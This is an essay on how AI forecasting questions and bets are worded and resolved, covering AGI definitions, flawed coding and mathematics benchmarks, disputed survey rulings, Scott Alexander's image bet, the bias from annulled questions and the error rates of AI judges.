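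In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a better-worded question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. This is the probability of a yes/no event, although it still combines beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. The same survey's median date of 2050 is the year experts expect the panel to agree, if it does so before 2100.

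### Precise criteria or a judge?

Anyone who asks about general AI has to choose between tests that may miss the point and a definition that needs a judge. The Metaculus question by Barnett (2020), *When will the first general AI system be devised*, relies mostly on tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies its criteria, lists four things that a single system must be able to do:

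- pass a two-hour Turing test by text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions meant to expose it as a machine
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions, when connected to suitable robotic hardware
- score at least 75% on every subject in MMLU and 90% on average
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, counting only its first answer to each

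The main advantage of such a list is that forecasters answer the same question year after year. In October 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus was October 2033. In 2026, with about 1,900 forecasters, it was November 2030. Since the criteria stayed the same, the change is evidence of how people's expectations of AI changed. With a vaguer question, some of the change could have come from forecasters revising what they meant by "general". A list also makes it harder for a judge to favour friends or protect a reputation.

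The disadvantage is that the four tests can give the wrong answer about whether a system is general. A system trained for them might pass them all and still be unable to learn an ordinary job. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the first system to satisfy the criteria would fall short of AGI, but only seven people had traded, and the question's author decides the answer. An AI might also do every office job in the world and still fail the tests because nobody had connected it to a robot and given it a model car.

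Something like this may be happening with Metaculus's easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). It requires one system to pass the kind of Turing test required for the Loebner silver medal, solve a set of language puzzles, do well on the math section of the SAT college entrance exam, and explore every room in the 1980s Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, argued in February 2026 that only the Atari game remained. A commenter in *Is weakly general AI already possible* had earlier thought it would be amusing if a text-based system failed on that technicality.

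Whether Mollick is right depends on how two of the question's requirements are read. The question requires one system to do everything, but he credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the puzzles to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. A newer model could probably do the puzzles and the SAT as well, but someone has to show it. He also described GPT-4.5's Turing test as weak. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* explains that in the contest's final, each of the four judges questioned one program and one person in each of four 25-minute rounds, and a program had to fool half the judges. Metaculus's administrators have interpreted the criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, which is much harder to pass than a casual chat. In 2026 the median forecast for this question was still September 2027, which must partly reflect when forecasters expect somebody to bother running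 the remaining tests on one system.

Precise criteria also need a judge. The harder question requires the system to pass the Turing test "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed. The question resolves as soon as one of three routes is met: the system demonstrates all four abilities, its developers credibly state that it has them, or Barnett and two experts he chooses decide by majority vote. A credible statement from the developers would therefore settle the question without a demonstration, so the date depends on the easiest route to meet, however strict the others are.

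LEAP defines AGI more broadly. A commercially available system must outperform nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. No test covers all of this, so a panel has to judge. This definition is closer to what most people want to know, and a panel can ignore a fluke or a change of name. Suppose the question is whether a government will nationalise an AI laboratory, and one takes over a struggling car company that has a self-driving research team. A sensible judge would answer "no", even though the wording might require a "yes".

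When a question leaves room for judgment, forecasters must also predict how the judge will read it, and fair judges can disagree. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades the predictions in a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner. One of them holds if it means only that the most advanced models stay proprietary. The grader chose a broader reading, because the essay's policy conclusions depend on it, and marked the prediction down. That choice is reasonable, but so is the objection Aschenbrenner could make that a narrower claim had come true. The grader also chose between the readings after seeing the outcome, when a judge is most open to bias.

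The different criteria also make forecasts hard to compare. The Metaculus median for general AI is 2030 and LEAP's is 2050, but this doesn't mean the two groups disagree by 20 years. Metaculus requires a robot to build a model car, while LEAP leaves out physical work but requires superiority in every other occupation and the agreement of most of its panel.

Precise criteria are usually better for a forecast about the next model, because suitable tests already exist and have little time to become irrelevant. No list of tests is likely to stay meaningful for decades, so a longer forecast justifies the extra uncertainty of using a judge. A question can combine the two by using a judge only where a test is missing. One older question about school mathematics resolved "yes" if a model scored 70% on a named set of problems, or if a council of experts was 95% sure that a competent laboratory could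 build a model that would. The 95% threshold keeps the council from resolving doubtful cases on a hunch, but the forecaster still has to guess how cautious its members will be.

### The programmer's week, rewritten

The question about OpenAI's next model could be rewritten as follows. The test is invented, but each condition settles one of the eight parts.

> Will OpenAI's next model complete at least 50 of the 100 tasks in version 1.0 of the Working Week test? The model is the first one that OpenAI releases to paying customers in 2027 and describes as its most capable, whatever its name. Later updates do not count. The test consists of 100 software tasks published on 1 January 2027, each of which took a professional programmer between 30 and 50 hours. The model gets one attempt at each task, with at most 50 million tokens. It uses the test's standard scaffold, with a command line and Python,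 but has no internet access and no human help after the start. A task counts as complete if the finished program passes all of its hidden checks. The first complete result from an evaluator independent of OpenAI decides the answer, if it is published within 90 days of the model's release. If OpenAI releases no such model by 31 December 2027, the question is annulled. If nobody publishes a result in time, three named experts who have made no forecast examine the other evidence. They answer "yes" or "no" if at least two are 90% sure, and otherwise annul the question.

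Forecasters could still argue about details, such as what happens if one of the hidden checks is faulty, but most disagreements about the answer would now be about what the model can do. However, the question has become narrower. A programmer's week also includes finding out what a customer wants and deciding which bugs can wait, and it might be that none of the 100 tasks requires either.

A second question can cover what the first leaves out: "Ninety days after the release, will at least three of five named engineering managers judge that the model can do most of the week-long assignments they give their programmers?" The managers would try the model on their own teams' work and publish their reasons. A forecaster who gives 70% to the first question and 30% to the second expects the model to do better on the test than on the managers' assignments, and the two results can show whether that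 expectation was right.

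## What happens when the test or the judgment changes after the forecast?

A clear question can still run into problems after people have answered it. Someone may discover that the test is faulty, a company may drop the category the question asks about, or the judge may change their mind about the same evidence. Such changes can alter the score of an unchanged forecast by a factor of two or more.

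### A coding test loses its value

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tasks that models still failed were faulty, and models had seen some of the answers in training.

Experienced engineers audited 138 of the 500 tasks, the ones that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests call a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct program that uses another name fails. In another, the description covers one bug, but the tests check for three.

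A model that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6%. The median forecast in AI Digest's 2025 survey was 88%, which a model could reach only by passing some of the faulty tasks. Models do pass some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the full test. For one of them, its written reasoning included when the software's developers had added a setting that the tests required but the description didn't. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of one task and its official solution from the task's ID alone.

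Epoch AI doubts that faulty tasks kept scores from rising above about 80%. It estimates the error rate at 5% to 10%, and notes that at least one model has solved 87% of the tasks in its own runs. The 87% figure may overstate how many tasks are sound, since a model can pass a faulty task by remembering the solution.

None of this should change the answer to a question about the record score at the end of 2025. Forecasters were asked for the best score on a particular set of 500 tasks, and that score was 80.9%. The audit is a reason to draw weaker conclusions about programming ability from the score, but it doesn't provide a corrected score for a judge to use instead.

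Questions that were still open in February have a different problem. If leading developers stop publishing their results, the published record may stall while models keep improving. A judge would then need to accept independent runs of the test, which anyone can still do, or the answer will depend mostly on who still reports results.

Switching to a newer test is risky too. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, adopted it for its public dashboard, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. OpenAI then audited that test as well, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If that estimate is right, a model must have passed many of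 the broken tasks to score 80.3%. Some of those tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, so the faults can raise a score as well as lower it.

### A mathematics test gets a new answer key

On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems in the old version. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest section, and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

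Errors in the problems or answer key of the old Tier 4 could make a correct solution count as wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the new version. The answer to "Will any model score at least 80% on Tier 4 by the end of 2026?" is therefore "yes" for the new version, but for the old one it depends on how many points the best model would have lost to the errors. A question about which model leads would have been safer, because the corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly intact, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

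Question writers have dealt with this risk in different ways. AI Digest's survey for 2026 includes a question about the best Tier 4 score. Under the rules of the matching Manifold market, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, an updated version counts if it has "comparable difficulty". It is debatable whether the new version qualifies, because Epoch AI meant the problems to be as hard as before, but high scores are easier to get on a test without impossible problems. Some time after the release of GPT-5.4, traders gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more, which will be the correct range if the new version counts.

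Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* instead refers to the top score on a linked leaderboard and has no rule about versions. If the linked page now shows the new version, the question has changed without anyone deciding to change it. A third market, about a computer-use test, has the strictest rule. Manifold will annul the market if the test's authors substantially modify or discontinue the test.

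Even "the original version" of a test can be ambiguous. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists several changes. Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens from November 2025. In January 2026, it regraded the answers to one Tier 4 problem and reran another after correcting it. Each of the 48 problems in the private set is worth 2.1 percentage points, so the 2025 record could have been different when looked up in December than in February.

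If a question asks about the original version of a test, the judge should answer it with results from an archived copy of that version, run under the rules in force when the question opened. The result may be uninformative, such as a "no" caused by a faulty answer key, but it answers the question forecasters were asked. If nobody runs the old version, the judge should annul the question instead of quietly substituting the new one. A question writer who prefers a useful answer can include a rule that allows the substitution, as long as forecasters see it before they answer.

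### Settling the 2025 survey

AI Digest's survey for 2025, whose median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close, shows how many small rulings such a result can depend on.

The official answer to the RE-Bench question was 1.13, close to the median forecast of 1.1, but it comes from a test of Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. An average score of 0.6 on the other two tasks would have lowered the result to 0.98, and an average of 1.5 would have raised it to 1.24. Epoch AI also thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested.

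Manifold settled the cash version of this question in February 2025, more than ten months early, because it was closing its cash markets. Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved* shows the result, which was a percentage for each range of scores, with none above 28%.

OSWorld caused more trouble because its creators replaced it. In July 2025 they released OSWorld-Verified, which changed most of the tasks, and new results on the original became scarce. In the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, Eli Lifland, who was responsible for settling the survey, first said that he would use the original test, estimate a score for it or cancel the question. There was no simple way to convert scores between the two versions, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from at most 28% on the original to about 36% on the replacement, while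 OpenAI's computer-use agent fell from 36% to about 31%.

In the end, scores on the replacement for the original OSWorld benchmark counted. Epoch AI first published a result of 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. It may have done so because the leaderboard's default view showed only some kinds of system, as one trader noticed, while the question counted any AI system. The correction doubled the error of the median forecast (60%) from 6.3 percentage points to 12.6, and raised the average error over the four benchmarks scored in percent from 8.5 points to 10.1. It also put the top score above the 72.4% that human testers scored on the original OSWorld, so the answer to a question about whether AI would match them would have changed from "no" to "yes".

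The same switch affected the scoring of *AI 2027*. *Checking in on AI-2027* compared the scenario's OSWorld forecast with results on OSWorld-Verified, and a reader pointed out that the forecast was about the original test. The writer acknowledged this but considered the two tests interchangeable, although the results for Claude and OpenAI's agent suggest that they are not.

The starting values shown to respondents also changed or turned out to be wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, the organisers replaced 55% with o3's 71.7% several weeks after the survey opened, and some respondents still reasoned from the lower figure. AI Digest later ruled that o3's score didn't count because it was the best of five attempts and the rules allowed only one. The best eligible score in December 2024 was 62%. A forecast of no change from 62% would have missed by 19 points, compared with 9 points from 71.7%, so the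 lower starting value makes the crowd's 7-point error look better by comparison.

The organisers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 on Cybench, so respondents saw a starting value of 35%. If respondents had expected the same gain from 45%, their median forecast would have been 72% and their error 10 points instead of 20. The revenue question also gave a starting value that was too low. It used $4.7 billion a year, based partly on figures from August 2024, when the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, or 3.4 times the starting value. The same growth from the correct value would have given about $22 billion. The result was $30.4 billion, so the outdated figure explains about 40% of the error.

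The questions about OpenAI's risk ratings were the hardest to settle, because OpenAI decides the ratings and can also redesign the scale. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from its framework and changed how it tracked the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By then two models had reached the Medium rating for cybersecurity and for autonomy, so those questions already had answers. In May, AI Digest expected to rule the other two questions ambiguous, but it eventually did so only for persuasion and answered the weapons question "yes".

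That decision matters a great deal for the crowd's record. The table uses its median probabilities, including 40% for persuasion.

| Weapons | Persuasion | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Annulled | Annulled | 0.14 |
| Yes (as settled) | Annulled (as settled) | 0.26 |
| Yes | No | 0.23 |

The crowd therefore looks fairly skilful under the rulings that AI Digest expected in May, but no better than a coin toss under the rulings it actually made.

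Lifland made forecasts in the survey, and he also settled its questions and chose how to score it. The AI Futures Project reports that he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for this reason. His anonymity kept him from gaining publicly from his own rulings, but those rulings also affected the ranks of three colleagues who are listed by name.

### One milestone out of 32

A single ruling can also noticeably change the score of a much longer list of forecasts. In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when each of 32 narrow tasks would become feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year if it chose to. Nobody outside the laboratories can observe that directly, so a reviewer who scored the forecasts in February 2023 counted only the tasks that AI had publicly achieved, and found ten.

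The reviewer gave the experts' median forecasts a Brier score of 0.19, then changed two rulings in March, which raised it to 0.21. The ruling on winning at the video game StarCraft made no difference, because the experts' forecast counted as 50%, which scores 0.25 either way. The whole increase came from the ruling on the other task, in which an AI has to explain concisely how it plays a game. The experts' forecast for that task counted as 10%, so changing the ruling from "no" to "yes" raised its score from 0.01 to 0.81, and the average over 32 tasks by 0.025.

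Other rulings were just as doubtful. The reviewer decided that AI could not yet write a high school history essay that would earn high marks, and a teacher gave a sample by ChatGPT 5 out of 9. A more generous judge might have counted the milestone as met, which would have added another 0.025.

The reviewer was 90% confident that the true number of achieved tasks was between 7 and 15. If five more of the tasks with 10% forecasts had counted as achieved, the experts would have scored 0.34, worse than someone who answered 50% every time. If three fewer had counted, they would have scored 0.14. The reviewer also found that the experts' forecasts scored better than the same forecasts with every date 1.5 times as far away (0.26) or 1.5 times as soon (0.29). That comparison also depends on which tasks are judged achieved, since each additional success favours the earlier dates.

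### Scott Alexander's image bet

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet $100 that AI would be able to draw complicated scenes accurately by June 2025. The terms were more precise than those of most bets about AI. An image generator would get five prompts, one of which asked for a child in a desert riding a llama with a bell on its tail, and would produce ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was right "in every particular". The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement between the two sides.

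Three months later, Alexander announced that he had won. Google's Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced the people in the prompts with robots, and he judged that Imagen got three of the five prompts right. Many of his readers disagreed. The data company Surge AI asked human raters to assess the images. According to a summary of Surge AI's *Evaluating Generative AI*, the raters found discrepancies and questioned whether the images met the terms.

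The bet therefore stayed open. Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, reports that DALL-E 3 and Midjourney also fell short in further tests in January 2024. Later that year, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* counted four successes out of five for a newer Google model, based on only four images per prompt. Alexander regarded such reports as unconfirmed. The clear success came with ChatGPT 4o, shortly before the deadline.

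The terms specified the number of prompts and images exactly but left the raters to decide what counted as correct. Suppose each image independently has a 10% chance of satisfying a lenient rater. The chance that at least one of the ten images for a prompt does is 65%, and the chance of winning, which requires success on at least three of five prompts, is 77%. If a stricter rater would accept only half as many images, the chance of winning falls to 32%.

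Alexander won under either reading because the bet ran for three years. Someone who had given the same result a 70% chance of happening by the end of 2023 would have scored 0.09 under his first judgment and 0.49 under the one that prevailed.

### How annulled questions distort a record

Annulling doubtful questions biases the record if most of them would have had the same answer, even though it seems fair because nobody gains or loses from it. Such a bias is likely in AI forecasting because developers have more reason to publish successes than failures.

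Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 to each of ten events, such as a new model passing ten different tests, and seven of them happen. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21. If the developer never published the three failures and the judge annulled those questions, the forecaster would score 0.09 on the seven that remain.

The score is better, but it is misleading because every event the forecaster gave a 70% chance now seems to have happened, which makes the forecasts look too low. The score of a second forecaster who gave all ten events a 95% chance would improve even more.

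| Forecast for every event | Score on all ten | Score after three failures are annulled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.0025 |

The overconfident forecaster loses on the full set and wins easily on what is left.

Resolving a question as "no" whenever nobody publishes a result avoids this bias but creates another, because some unpublished results would have been successes. A better practice is to publish the forecasts for annulled questions and give the range of scores they could have produced. In this example, the first forecaster's score would be between 0.09 and 0.21, and readers could see that the record doesn't justify the lower figure.

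People also disagree about when to annul a question. One question in Manifold's collection for 2026 was whether GPT-4o would remain available to free users of ChatGPT. The question's creator had thought the model was still free, but was using a paid subscription without realising it. A trader argued that the question was invalid, because something that isn't free at the start of the year can't remain free. The creator answered "no" instead, arguing that the model had been free until August 2025. Anyone who had bet on "no" because they knew the model was no longer free profited from that ruling, and would have gained nothing from an annulment.

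### Which remedies work?

An archived version of the test is the best protection against a change in the tasks. However, someone has to pay to run new models on the old problems, and if the problems are public, the archive becomes less useful as their answers spread into training data. It also can't help when it's unclear what a word such as "plateau" means.

For such cases, the forecasters can agree on a judge in advance. *2025 in AI predictions* describes a bet that a mathematician will settle on 31 December 2030 by saying whether AI has produced any interesting mathematical research. Both sides can study the judge's opinions before they bet. The same article also judges a forecast made without such an agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The article marks this as false "in the relevant sense"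 and rejects the number of lines as a measure. That's a reasonable reading, but Amodei never agreed to it. Naming a judge also doesn't guarantee that the rule will stay the same, as Lifland's change of position on OSWorld shows.

A panel reduces the influence of one person's mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The gain is smaller when the wording itself is misleading, because the judges tend to make the same mistake. A panel can also settle questions that have no agreed answer. Alexander reports in *Open Thread 446* that he won $250,000 in a bet on the origin of COVID, which depended on whether polls of superforecasters would shift towards a laboratory leak over two years. He kept the terms secret to avoid influencing the result. Such a bet is easy to settle, but like the LEAP questions, it is about what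 a panel will believe.

Fallback rules, such as "use the updated version" or "annul if the test changes", are easy to add and work best when they leave little to interpret. "Annul if the test changes" is clear but would discard many questions, since most important AI tests now change within a year or two. A rule that accepts a test of "comparable difficulty" would keep those questions, but someone would have to judge whether the difficulty is comparable.

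AI systems can do much of the checking cheaply, and researchers are starting to learn their error rates. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed that 200 of them were broken, while human engineers confirmed 249. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed. In FrontierMath, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and the version released after human review corrected errors in 42%. Those two figures may not count the same kinds of error, but in both audits the AI reviewers seem to have missed some faults.

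The best figure for how accurately AI agents settle forecasting questions is the estimated 95% for those that Bosse and colleagues used. A 5% error rate hardly affects the scores of cautious forecasts. If the agents are as likely to mistake a yes for a no as a no for a yes, the expected score of a calibrated forecaster who always says 0.7 worsens from 0.210 to 0.218. For a calibrated forecaster who always says 0.95, it worsens from 0.048 to 0.088. Automated judging therefore makes the best forecasters on easy questions look much worse than they are.

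Asking a second AI model doesn't necessarily catch these errors. For *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, which of her predictions had come true. Both answered that AI could probably already make a good visual novel from a one-paragraph prompt, and cited games sold as almost entirely the work of AI. Cotra suspected that most of those games had taken far more than one paragraph of guidance, so the evidence didn't meet her condition. She still thought the prediction had probably come true, for other reasons.

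When people correct an AI judge by rechecking some of its answers, choosing those answers at random avoids biasing the forecasters' scores and also gives an estimate of the judge's error rate. If people rechecked only the answers that contradict a confident forecast, because those look most like mistakes, they would remove the errors that hurt forecasters and leave the ones that help them. Everyone's score would then look better than it should.
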